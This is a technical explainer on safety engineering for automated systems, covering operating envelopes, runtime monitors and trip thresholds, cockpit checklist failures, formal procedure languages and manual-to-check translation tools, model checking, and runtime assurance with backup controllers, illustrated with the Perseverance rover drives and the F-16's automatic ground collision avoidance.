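If waves forecast at 2.5 m reach 3.0 m, the success rate doesn't change with waves from ahead, but it falls by a third with waves off the bow. No single factor on wave height can represent both cases. Gutsch and colleagues recommend forecasts that separate waves by direction and, where possible, sets of forecasts from which planners can calculate a probability of success.

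They also warn against basing a limit on the typical worst movement during an operation. Under the usual statistical model of wave response, the worst movement exceeds its most likely value in about 63% of cases and its average value in about 43%. For operations where exceeding the limit could injure someone, they prefer a value that the movement exceeds in only 10%, 5% or 1% of cases.

These percentages are only as accurate as the simulation. For example, a steady current in line with the waves improved the results, because it gave the thrusters a constant force to push against. A planner who assumes such a current when the real one comes from the side may make the operation look safer than it is.

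### A limit for each step

The steps of a procedure can have different envelopes. Norwegian Dynamics includes the phase of a lift among the inputs needed to calculate the lift's wave limits. A load may hang safely above the deck in waves that would damage it in the splash zone, where it passes through the water's surface.

Suppose that the forecast limits for the four steps of a lift are as follows, with the factor already applied. The figures are illustrative.

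| Step | Planned time | Forecast limit | Forecast waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift from the deck | Hour 0 to 1 | 2.0 m | 1.3 m |
| Lower through the splash zone | Hour 1 to 2 | 1.5 m | 1.3 m |
| Lower to the seabed | Hour 2 to 5 | 2.5 m | 1.4 m, rising to 1.7 m |
| Place on the foundation | Hour 5 to 6 | 1.8 m | 1.7 m |

Applying the strictest wave-height limit, 1.5 m, to the whole lift would rule it out, even though every step is within its own limit. A uniform limit of 2.0 m would allow the lift, but would also let the crew lower the load through the splash zone later, when the waves are too high. If the forecast is 1.4 m for hour 2 to 3 and 1.6 m for hour 3 to 4, the crew can run one hour late but not two. The envelope therefore includes a latest start time for the splash-zone step, and if the crew misses it, they return the load to the deck.

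In general, let $E_k$ be the envelope of step $k$, which runs from time $s_k$ to time $f_k$, and let $c(t)$ be the expected conditions at time $t$. The system may leave one safe stopping point for the next only if

$$c(t) \in E_k \quad \text{for all } t \in [s_k, f_k]$$

for every step in between. This must also hold for any delay that the contingency allows, because a delay in one step moves the later steps into different weather.

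The same approach suits the software agent. It could read records while staff are editing them, because it can reread them later. Deleting the old copies is a commit point, so that step needs a narrower envelope, with nobody editing and a recent, tested backup.

### Detecting an exit

During a run, the system or its operator has to keep comparing current conditions with the envelope. ISO wants this comparison to predict an exit from the envelope early enough for the vehicle to reach a safe state, hand control to a person or continue with reduced performance. The standard does not specify how to monitor each condition, so designers have to work out the margins themselves.

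The monitor should react before the true limit because sensors have errors and stopping takes time. For a condition that becomes dangerous as it rises, a simple rule is

$$\text{trip value} = L - e - r\,(t_d + t_s),$$

where $L$ is the limit, $e$ the largest expected sensor error, $r$ the fastest credible rise, $t_d$ the time needed to detect and confirm the change, and $t_s$ the time needed to reach a safe state. Suppose that a gangway is safe in winds up to 15 m/s, the wind gauge can be wrong by 1 m/s and the wind can rise by 0.2 m/s each minute. If confirming a reading takes one minute and clearing the gangway takes nine, people should start leaving at 12 m/s.

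The threshold for resuming operation needs to differ from the threshold for stopping. If the crew reconnected the gangway as soon as the wind fell below 12 m/s, a wind hovering around that value would make them connect and disconnect it repeatedly, with some risk each time. They might instead wait until the wind has stayed below 10 m/s for half an hour. Continuing to operate after conditions leave the envelope needs stronger justification than waiting to resume. ISO's allowance of two minutes in heavy rain is acceptable only if the vehicle can drive safely in heavy rain for that long. Designers should not use such an allowance to excuse a slow monitor.

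The monitor must also measure whatever limits the operation. In the gangway simulations, the thrusters rarely used more than about half their capacity, even in seas where the operation was impossible. An alarm on thruster load would not have sounded when the gangway reached the end of its travel. On a drilling rig in the same study, the thrusters did reach their limit, so the alarm would have been useful there.

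Fisher, Collins and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose that a system carry two descriptions to check itself against. A self model describes how each component should behave, and a safety model lists the assumptions under which an assessor certified the system. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can detect the fault at once from the self model. But a sensor that has lost its calibration may send wrong values at the normal rate. The system can detect this only if it can also check the values themselves, for example against a second sensor or against physical limits on how fast a value can change.

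Sensors cannot measure some conditions. A shuttle cannot directly measure how slippery the road ahead is, but its designers can use air temperature as a substitute and exclude operation below 3 °C. An agent cannot detect that an auditor will need the old records next week, so a person has to confirm before the run that nobody will need them. ISO allows a safety operator or dispatcher to do the monitoring during trials. A person's confirmation goes out of date like any other reading, so it should have an expiry time, and the system should treat an expired confirmation as an exit from the envelope.

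### Deriving an envelope from data

Experts usually define the operating envelope early in a project, but they may not know how dozens of conditions interact. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose calculating it from recorded operations instead.

Their method treats each recorded situation as a point $x_i$ in a space with one dimension per condition, such as altitude or speed. After removing duplicates, it places a smooth bump on every point that engineers have labelled as inside the envelope:

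$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right).$$

This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the marine factor. It measures how close a new situation, $x$, is to a recorded one, from 0 to 1. The matrix $\Sigma_i$ sets the width of the bump, which is large where recorded points lie close together and small around isolated ones. The method then combines the bumps:

$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr).$$

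A situation counts as inside the envelope if $\alpha(x)$ reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the inside points and choose what share of such points they will accept excluding by mistake, such as 10%. If the data include situations known to be outside the envelope, the method shrinks the nearby bumps until all of those situations fall below the threshold.

A simpler approach is to draw the tightest convex boundary around all the data, like a rubber band around pins on a board, but this also encloses any gaps in the data. On an artificial envelope made of two separate regions, the new method's calculated envelope overlapped the true one with a score of 0.855, compared with 0.488 for the convex boundary, where 1 is a perfect match. On a ring-shaped envelope the two methods scored about the same, but the convex boundary wrongly included the hole in the middle.

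Christensen and colleagues also tested the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with separate vertical and horizontal parts. They used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part, then checked a million new points for each against the known envelope. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted were inside the envelope. But at the threshold meant to exclude 10% of operational states, it accepted only 59% of the valid points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The recorded flights did not cover large parts of the permitted range, so the method treated those parts as outside the envelope.

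Another test measured how often each method wrongly accepted points from a region that had been removed from the vertical envelope. The convex boundary accepted 55% of them, while the new method accepted 4%. The new method's rate fell to about 0.6% once it had examples from that region labelled as outside the envelope.

The 10% allowance is a problem for long runs. If each of 20 independent checks had a 10% chance of wrongly reporting an exit, only about 12% of healthy runs would finish without a false alarm. Real readings are not independent, so the alarms would probably cluster in fewer runs, but designers should still set the allowance for a whole run rather than for a single check. The method also became less reliable with sparse data in five dimensions. At a fixed threshold, the overlap with the true envelope depended heavily on the chosen bump width and was at most 0.029 under the standard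 rule. A procedure with six kinds of condition could easily have more than five dimensions.

### Starting from hazards instead

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derive the envelope's conditions from what could go wrong. Their example is a car that parks itself and must not hit pedestrians. They list the abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and trace the events that could defeat each one. Fog can hide a pedestrian and a wet surface can lengthen the braking distance, so both become conditions in the envelope, each divided into measurable bands. The band for light rain, for example, ends at 0.25 cm an hour, the same limit as in ISO's example.

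A Bayesian network, a model of how causes change the probabilities of their effects, links these conditions to uncertainty in the object detector and its training data. During a run, the car feeds the current light, rain, fog and speed into the network, which returns an estimate of how likely the detector is to work correctly and a variance that indicates how uncertain that estimate is. These outputs can reveal that a combination of conditions is dangerous even when each condition is within its own limits. The car can also respond to them by slowing down before it reaches a hard boundary.

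Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use simulated drives to refine the boundaries, and their published example shows why an engineer has to review the results. One learned rule for heavy rain and speeds above about 57 km/h allows visibility up to 2,615 metres but excludes anything clearer. Two other rules contradict each other, since one excludes every speed above about 44 km/h and the other allows speeds above 57 km/h in lighter rain. The rules presumably reflect which simulated drives happened to fail, and nobody should use them as safety limits without finding out why those drives failed.

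### What the data leave out

The main objection to deriving an envelope from data is that the data cover only conditions the system has already met. Christensen and colleagues accept this. Their envelope shows where operational data are dense, not necessarily where operation is safe. If pilots have landed safely in a dangerous crosswind fifty times by luck, those landings count as fifty points inside the envelope.

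The method is cautious about conditions that nobody has met, because it places them outside the envelope, although the aircraft test shows that this can rule out a lot of valid operation. This caution does not help in the case of the lucky pilots, where engineers need to label the crosswind landings as outside or add their own exclusion. Christensen and colleagues intend their method to support expert judgment in this way. They regard the calculated envelope as one piece of evidence in a safety case, and have not tested how well the method works with wrong labels or with conditions that change after development.

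Engineers can update the envelope as new data arrive, but a system that always stays inside its envelope collects little data from beyond it. Widening the envelope therefore requires simulation or supervised trials in which a person can take over. The results depend on how realistic the simulation is or how quickly the person reacts.

Hazard analysis addresses this better, because analysts can identify a danger that has never occurred and notice when a condition is missing from the data. If nobody recorded ice on the wings, a flight with icy wings may look the same in the data as a normal one, and the method will place it inside the envelope. Adding more flights would not correct this until someone recorded the ice.

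## Writing a procedure that a machine can follow and check

An aircraft can be well inside its operating envelope and still crash because the crew left out a step. Pilots use written checklists to prevent such omissions. Research on how pilots use these lists, and why the lists sometimes fail, is a good starting point for anyone writing a procedure for a machine.

### How cockpit checklists fail

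In August 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 took off from Detroit without extending its flaps and slats, the movable surfaces on the edges of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people on board and two people on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1988) found that the probable cause was that the crew didn't use the taxi checklist, which would have made them check the flaps. The aircraft also had an alarm for this mistake, but it had no electrical power. The NTSB traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker but found nothing wrong with the breaker.

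A year later, a Delta Air Lines crew did run the checklist and still took off from Dallas–Fort Worth without flaps. Degani and Wiener report in *Cockpit Checklists* that the voice recorder picked up one pilot calling out "flaps" and another giving the required reply in less than a second, which left little time to look. Many pilots told Degani and Wiener that they had at some point looked at a control in the wrong position, seen it as correct and answered accordingly.

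Degani and Wiener had also watched 42 crews on 72 flights without telling them the purpose of the study. Some pilots touched the checklist card without taking it out of its slot, then recited the items from memory. Others called several items at once and got several replies at once. The pilot reading the list often didn't look up to check whether the reply was true. The researchers did not set out to measure how common these habits were.

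Interruptions caused other omissions. One crew in Denver reached the fuel item before the fuel had arrived, postponed it, finished the list and took off. About ten minutes later the second officer noticed that nobody had fuelled the aircraft. The crew member who reported this estimated that fuel arrived after the checklist on about three departures in four, so the list was in the wrong order for that airport. A paper card also does not record which items are unfinished.

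*Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (Dismukes and Berman, 2008) reports that, of 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 attributed mainly to crew error, five involved a forgotten critical task that the checklist did not catch. This count cannot give a failure rate because it leaves out the flights on which a checklist did catch the mistake. But *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) concludes from cockpit observations that checklists are less effective than people generally assume.

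### Directing an action and confirming a state

Airlines use checklists in two ways. With a do-list, one pilot reads an item, the other carries it out, and they move to the next. With challenge and response, the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory and then use the list to confirm what they have done. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, point out that a do-list lacks this redundancy, so if an interruption makes the crew skip an item, there is no second pass to catch it.

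Most operators use their normal checklists to confirm steps that the crew has already done from memory, according to Boorman (2001). But crews rarely practise emergencies enough to rely on memory. PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023) quotes the American regulator's policy of preferring "challenge-do-verify" in emergencies. The crew performs each action when the list calls for it and verifies the result before going on. Inspectors should not accept a list that only confirms finished work unless the operator has substantial evidence that it works in an emergency.

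A program that executes a list one line at a time is using a do-list. If it stores "flaps = 15" when it sends the command, then reads that stored value to confirm the flap position, it will give the expected response, like the Delta pilot, even if the flaps are in the wrong position.

Degani and Wiener recommend that pilots reply with the value they see, such as an altimeter setting of 30.10, instead of "set" or "checked". A machine's log should likewise record "Flap position 15.1 degrees, left and right sensors, 14:02:07" instead of "flaps complete", so that a later reader can compare the entry with other records.

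Some of their advice changes when a machine does the checking. They recommend putting critical items near the start of a list, because the risk of interruption grows as the crew works through it. The NTSB had earlier asked for a reminder of critical items immediately before take-off, when the crew is busiest. A computer can do both: it can check the flaps while the aircraft is taxiing, when there is still time to fix them, and again before the take-off run in case they have moved since.

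### The parts of a step

A machine needs more than an instruction to both carry out a step and check it. The table uses the flaps as an example, and its figures are illustrative.

| Part of the step | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What must be true before the step begins | Hydraulic pressure is normal and the required setting is known |
| Action | What the system does | Command the flaps to 15 degrees |
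| Expected effect | How the world should change | Both flaps move steadily from 0 to 15 degrees |
| Independent confirmation | Evidence from outside the command path | Sensors on the flaps themselves read 14 to 16 degrees |
| Time limit | How long the effect may take | 30 seconds |
| Invariants | What must stay true throughout | The left and right flaps stay within 2 degrees of each other |
| Reversibility | Whether the system can undo the step, and until when | The crew can change the setting until the take-off run |
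| Response to failure | What happens if any other part is not met | Stop before the runway and alert the crew |

The postcondition consists of the expected effect and its confirmation. Writing them separately forces the author to name the sensor, so a reviewer can check whether it would still read correctly if the command went wrong. A time limit catches a step that neither succeeds nor fails, such as a valve that stops halfway, and keeps the agent from waiting indefinitely.

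Procedure writers often state preconditions as facts about the world, such as "the vessel is empty", when the system needs evidence of those facts. The vessel may be empty by luck, even if the controller has not confirmed it. The controller can check a precondition such as "the level sensor has read empty within the past minute".

The reversibility entry marks the commit points, where the most careful checks belong.

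### Languages and standards for procedures

PLEXIL, a language that NASA researchers developed for carrying out plans on spacecraft and robots, can express most of these parts. A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes, each of which either does something or groups other nodes. The plan's author can attach several conditions to a node. The node waits until its start condition becomes true, then fails if its precondition does not hold at that point. While the node runs, the executive (the program that carries out the plan) monitors the invariant. When the end condition becomes true, the executive tests the postcondition and records success or failure. Other nodes can then respond to the outcome.

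For the flaps, the start condition might be that taxiing has begun and the precondition that hydraulic pressure is normal. An author who made normal pressure a start condition instead could leave the aircraft waiting indefinitely for pressure that will never return. PLEXIL also leaves the choice of evidence to the author, so a postcondition can check a flap sensor or merely an acknowledgement that the flap computer received the command.

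ISA-88, a standard for chemical and other plants that make products in batches, divides a procedure into unit procedures, operations and phases. When a plant makes resin, for instance, the unit procedure for the reactor might include an operation called "prepare reactor", with a phase called "purge". The standard separates the recipe, which describes what is needed to make the product, from the equipment control that opens the valves. It also gives example states for a procedure, such as held and aborted.

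This separation lets engineers test a purge phase once and use it in many recipes. However, a new recipe may give the phase a pressure or volume that nobody tested. The phase therefore needs preconditions on its settings, with limits taken from the tests.

ISA-106 covers plants that run continuously, such as refineries, where the long procedures are mostly start-ups, shutdowns and changes of operating conditions. It describes a task as a command, the work itself and verification of the result. People may do some or all of the work, so an operator can open a valve by hand while the control system checks the flow. Because verification is a named part of the task, a reviewer can see when it is missing. The standard cannot supply the right limit for a particular vessel, which has to come from the chemistry and the hazard analysis.

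### A purge that passes its checklist and fails

Before a plant lets flammable vapour into a vessel full of air, it has to remove most of the oxygen. One method is to pressurise the vessel with nitrogen, let the gases mix and then vent the mixture. If the absolute pressure rises from $P_L$ to $P_H$ and falls back to $P_L$ in each cycle, the oxygen fraction after $k$ cycles is

$$y_k = y_s + (y_0 - y_s)\left(\frac{P_L}{P_H}\right)^k,$$

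where $y_0$ is the fraction at the start and $y_s$ is the fraction in the nitrogen supply. The formula assumes complete mixing and a constant temperature. With pure nitrogen and a rise from 1 to 3 bar, each cycle leaves a third of the oxygen fraction.

| Cycles completed | Pure nitrogen, 3 bar | Pure nitrogen, 2 bar | Nitrogen with 0.5% oxygen, 3 bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 10.5% | 7.3% |
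| 2 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Suppose the plant requires less than 1% oxygen, so its engineers write a procedure with three purge cycles. One day the nitrogen supply reaches only 2 bar. A controller that opens and closes the valves three times and counts the cycles will correctly check off every step and report that the purge is complete, even though the vessel still contains 2.6% oxygen.

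Checking the pressure would catch the weak supply but miss the impure nitrogen in the last column, whereas measuring oxygen catches both. The postcondition should therefore be an oxygen reading below 1%, with three cycles planned to reach it. If the reading is still too high, the procedure can allow two more cycles before it stops and calls an operator. That would be enough in both faulty cases in the table.

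The analyser can also fail, and a reading stuck at zero would pass the check immediately. A good precondition is that the analyser reads about 21% oxygen while the vessel still contains air. After that, the controller can compare each reading with the value it calculates from the measured pressures. A reading of 10.5% after the first cycle, instead of 7%, suggests that the supply pressure is 2 bar, and the controller can detect this two cycles before the final check. The sample must represent the whole vessel, because gas near the nitrogen inlet could contain almost no oxygen while air remains in a side pipe.

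The hazards determine the rest of the step. The feed valve must stay closed throughout, the pressure must remain below the vessel's limit, and nobody may be inside, since nitrogen can suffocate a person without warning. Each pressurisation has a time limit, so a slow rise in pressure reveals a leak or an empty supply. The plant can undo the purge by ventilating with air. Opening the feed valve after the purge is the risky transition, so the controller needs a fresh oxygen reading just before opening it.

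### Turning a manual into formal checks

Someone has to turn existing manuals into steps like these, and a long manual may contain hundreds of rules. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate manuals into tests for agents. To look for mistakes in the translation, it uses a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

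The main example is a company's rules for buying equipment. If an item is in stock, an employee must assign a warehouse picker to fetch it and must not order a new one. The language model uses part of the manual to generate a specific request, such as one for a monitor that is in stock. It then writes checks on the sequence of tool calls an agent makes in response, such as a check that the agent never creates a purchase order.

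Separately, the model writes a description of the same rules as states and transitions. For a tool call $t_i$ at position $i$, a transition has the form

$$t_i = \text{assign picker} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{in stock}_i \wedge \text{picker assigned}_{i+1}.$$

The precondition is that the item must be in stock before the call, and the postcondition is that the system records an assigned picker after it. A solver can handle both conditions in this form.

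The solver searches for a sequence that passes all the checks but breaks a precondition. Finding one suggests that a check is missing. For each check, the solver also searches for a sequence that the description allows and only that check rejects. If it finds one, the check may be too strict. A language model then proposes a repair, and the solver searches again, for up to five rounds.

Anand and colleagues generated 703 test cases from six manuals and kept 285. They discarded cases that still needed human review after five rounds, then inspected the rest and removed a few more. The low yield does little harm to a test suite, but it would matter more for a procedure in service, because an operator cannot discard a safety rule that is hard to translate.

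They then ran six language models on the 285 tasks, five times each. None came close to full compliance. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% involved a required tool call that the agent had not made, and only 2% involved the right calls in the wrong order. The missing call was most often a lookup. When asked to exchange an item in a shop order, the best model made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed and did not try to modify it. Two smaller models looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it in all five attempts. Most of the models were small, so the failure rates are weak evidence about the leading agents of late 2026, but requiring a lookup before each change is sensible for any agent.

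The solver examined sequences of at most 16 calls, so it could not find conflicts that arise only in longer procedures. The same model, GPT-5.4, wrote both the checks and the description, and could in principle have misread a rule the same way in both. Anand and colleagues found no such case when they inspected the accepted tests.

One of their published cases has a subtler weakness. An employee asks for a laptop, and the formal precondition for assigning a picker is that the laptop is in stock, but none of the case's checks requires the agent to confirm this. An agent that guessed correctly would pass, even though it had no more basis for its guess than the Delta pilot had for the reply about the flaps.

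### Turning laboratory rules into guards

*LabGuard* (Yang, Ji et al., 2026) translates safety rules into guards that check a laboratory robot's actions as it works. For example, one rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. A fine-tuned language model turns this rule into a record with six fields: the type of rule, the substances, the condition to test, the actions it applies to, the severity and the response. The resulting guard activates whenever the robot is about to pour, transfer or mix, and blocks the action if it would add one substance to a destination that already holds the other.

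A compiler then matches the record to a monitor template and fills in the details. It rejects records with missing fields or unknown substances. Rejecting a record is safer than running a malformed monitor, but it leaves the hazard unmonitored, so engineers need to treat each rejected record as unfinished work.

Yang and colleagues started with 203 rules from safety manuals, hazard statements, reference works and experts, and expanded them to 812 examples by paraphrasing. They tested the translator on kinds of source absent from its training data. It identified the actions to which a rule applied with a score of 79.4 out of 100, but reproduced the exact condition in only 23.1% of cases. That figure is probably too low, because the scoring can count equivalent conditions as different. Still, a guard that tests for the wrong temperature may be useless even if it activates when it should.

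Unsafe events occurred in 23.8% of simulated episodes with guards from the full translator, and in 39.5% with guards from the same base model without the extra training. This difference measures the benefit of better translation, not of having guards at all. A simple translator based on text patterns reached 34.2%, closing about a third of the gap.

A separate test replayed 70 unsafe scenarios. Guards built from human-labelled rules caught 54, and guards from the full translator caught 41. The 16 scenarios that the human-labelled rules missed needed types of monitor that did not exist, such as one that tracks a reaction as it gives off heat, so better translation could recover at most 13 of the 29 that the translator's guards missed. All of these tests took place in simulation, where the software has the contents of each container on record, whereas a real robot would have to identify them.

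### Rules that are ambiguous, missing or wrong

Many errors in translating a procedure for a machine start in the manual. Suppose the purge procedure includes the instruction "pressurise to 2 bar". Engineers often measure pressure relative to the atmosphere, in which case the writer meant about 3 bar absolute, and three cycles leave 0.8% oxygen. If the controller treats the figure as absolute, it stops at 2 bar absolute, and three cycles leave 2.6%. An experienced operator may know which the writer meant, but a rule for a machine has to state the unit and the reference point.

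Anand and colleagues found that the conflicts their software could not repair came mainly from ambiguous passages. A person with authority over the procedure should decide what these passages mean and record the decision next to the original text. If a programmer or a language model picks one reading without flagging it, the resulting check looks as definite as one based on a clear rule.

Some rules are clear to a person but cannot be usefully formalized in terms of the available tools. In an airline manual from the MANTRA tests, one rule is that the crew should not tell passengers about a bomb threat. Banning all announcements would also stop the crew from giving safety instructions, and banning a particular sentence would still let them reveal the threat in other words. Such a rule needs human judgment, or at least a checker that can assess the meaning of an announcement, and the procedure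 should mark it as not covered by the formal checks.

A rule can also be missing from the part of the manual that the translator reads. In rules for treating patients in a video game, one passage recommended food high in glucose for diabetes and gave cookies as an example, but the full list of suitable foods was elsewhere. The generated check accepted only cookies, so it would have failed an agent that gave cake. Anand and colleagues fixed the check by hand. Searching the whole manual can prevent this sort of error, but it cannot recover a rule that nobody wrote down.

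Wrong rules are harder to catch because a faithful translation preserves them. If a manual requires three purge cycles but no oxygen reading, the checks and the formal description will both require three cycles, so a solver will find no conflict between them. To find the error, someone has to compare the rule with something outside the manual, such as the physics of purging or the hazard list.

### Checking the procedure before release

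Engineers can look for some of these errors before the procedure controls any equipment. In model checking, a program explores every state that a simplified model of the system can reach and searches for one that breaks a requirement. Engineers often write the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For the purge, the requirement would be that the feed valve never opens while the oxygen level is 1% or higher.

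Suppose the model allows a supply pressure of 2 or 3 bar. With the procedure that counts cycles, the model checker finds a failure and prints the path to it: weak supply, three cycles, feed valve open at 2.6% oxygen. With the procedure that measures oxygen, no such path exists as long as the analyser works. If the engineers add a stuck analyser to the model, the failure returns, and they can check whether the comparison with the calculated values removes it.

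The result depends on what the engineers put into the model. If they assume the supply always reaches 3 bar, both procedures pass. They also have to leave details out, because the number of states grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

In 2012, the human-factors researchers Matthew Bolton and Ellen Bass applied model checking to an airliner's "Before Landing" checklist. They modelled the checklist together with the pilot's behaviour and the aircraft's automation, and examined how changes to the design could affect the spoilers, panels that rise from the wings after touchdown to reduce lift and help the brakes. The pilot arms the spoilers before landing so that they deploy automatically. If the pilot forgets, the aircraft may need more runway, and if the spoilers deploy in the air, the aircraft loses lift it still needs. A reader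 can confirm that the checklist includes "arm spoilers", but a model checker can search the combinations of pilot timing and automation behaviour that determine whether that step is safe.

Simulation follows particular runs through a more detailed model. NASA used it in December 2025 for the first AI-planned drives on another planet. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a route with waypoints for the Perseverance rover. Mars is too far away for anyone on Earth to steer the rover as it drives, so the plan has to be sound before the rover sets off.

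The engineers ran the drive commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and verified more than 500,000 telemetry variables. NASA JPL says they did this to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

NASA JPL says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, adds that engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided that part of the route more finely. The accounts are compatible if NASA JPL means only the original route. The ripples also show a limit of simulation, since a digital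 twin can test commands against the terrain in its data, but engineers need another source, such as the ground-level pictures, to find terrain that the data show poorly.

Two successful drives are too few to estimate how often such plans would fail, but the way the engineers divided the work is easier to apply to other systems. Claude proposed the route, a separate simulation tested the commands, and people compared the plan with images that Claude had not used. Once the drive had begun, checks on Earth could no longer help, but the rover's own navigation system could still steer around obstacles between waypoints.

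## Watching for immediate danger and switching to a backup

Some dangers during a run develop within seconds, too fast to replan or call an operator, so the response has to be ready in advance. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the system and, when danger is close, replaces the output of a component that engineers do not fully trust with the output of a backup that they do.

### The Simplex design

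*A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024) describes Simplex, probably the most common form of runtime assurance. It has four parts. An advanced controller does the normal work and may be too complex to verify, for instance if it is a neural network. A backup controller does less, but engineers can show that it is safe. A monitor checks the system's state at short intervals, and a switch passes on commands from one controller or the other.

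Suppose a neural network flies a survey drone that must stay over a field, and the backup can only brake to a hover. Several times a second, the monitor reads the drone's position and speed. While the drone has enough room to stop, the switch sends the network's commands to the motors. When that room is nearly gone, the switch connects the backup instead, which brakes. The network can take over again once the drone is safely clear of the boundary.

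The design works only if the backup can still keep the system safe when it takes over. A fast drone 30 m from the edge of the field is still inside it, but may already be unable to stop in time. The monitor therefore has to check whether the backup could keep the drone inside the field, which is a stricter test than whether the drone is inside now. It also has to allow for what the network might do before the next check.

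### How early to switch

For a drone flying straight at a boundary, the switching distance is

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e,$$

where $v$ is the speed over the ground, $t$ the delay before braking starts, $a$ the braking deceleration and $e$ the largest expected position error. At 20 m/s, a drone that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. A delay of half a second adds 10 m and a position error of 5 m adds another 5, so the monitor must act 65 m from the boundary.

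The table shows how this distance changes, rounded up to the next metre. In the wind cases, the autopilot is assumed to hold airspeed at 20 m/s, so a 5 m/s tailwind raises ground speed to 25 m/s.

| Case | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air, braking at 4 m/s² | 10 m | 50 m | 65 m |
| Braking at only 3 m/s² | 10 m | 66.7 m | 82 m |
| Tailwind of 5 m/s | 12.5 m | 78.1 m | 96 m |
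| Tailwind and weaker braking | 12.5 m | 104.2 m | 122 m |
| Headwind of 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 28.1 m | 41 m |
| The network accelerates at 4 m/s² during the delay | 10.5 m | 60.5 m | 76 m |

If the monitor still switched at 65 m when the drone could brake at only 3 m/s², the drone could cross the boundary at 10 m/s, even though the monitor, switch and backup had all worked as designed. A real tailwind may be worse than the table shows, because it can also weaken the braking. Engineers therefore need to measure the braking with a low battery, a full load and the strongest wind in the operating envelope.

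The last row is easy to overlook. The 65 m figure assumes that the drone holds a steady 20 m/s until the brakes act, but an untrusted controller might accelerate before then. Either the switching distance must allow for the worst acceleration the controller could command, or a trusted speed limiter must prevent that acceleration.

A larger margin leaves the drone less space to work in. If the monitor always acted 65 m from the edge, only a 70 m strip of a 200 m wide field would be left for the survey. Calculating the distance from the current speed avoids most of this loss, since at 5 m/s the drone needs only 11 m.

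### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a runtime assurance system in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. In a hard turn, blood can drain from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout, and a disoriented pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over when such a crash is imminent. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet within seconds, then automatically rolled upright and climbed.

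Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares that path with a stored terrain map. If it predicts a collision, it first prompts the pilot to pull away. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-G climb and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

Shapiro reports that the system must meet three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because a badly timed recovery can itself be dangerous. The system must stay within the limits of the aircraft and the pilot, and leave pilots free to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.

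Auto GCAS limits nuisance activations by using the aircraft's predicted path, much as the drone's monitor can use its current speed. A system that acted below a fixed height would interrupt every low-level flight. Auto GCAS also starts the recovery only "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed it with Lockheed Martin. Starting this late leaves little room for error in the position, the map or the predicted climb. Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* presents a design for such systems that estimates the uncertainty in both the terrain and the escape path, and checks the integrity of its data before commanding a manoeuvre.

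The laboratory's test programme, which ended in 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of operational use, the true failure rate would be below about one in 560 with 95% confidence. But testers chose the situations, so the result is weaker evidence about situations they did not think to test.

The system has a strong record in service. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), an Israeli news report from 2 December, cites a newer total of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s from the head of the Israeli division of Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer.

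The count depends on what qualifies as a save. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves on the F-22, which uses a different version of the system, while Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the system gave a warning and the pilot recovered the aircraft by hand.

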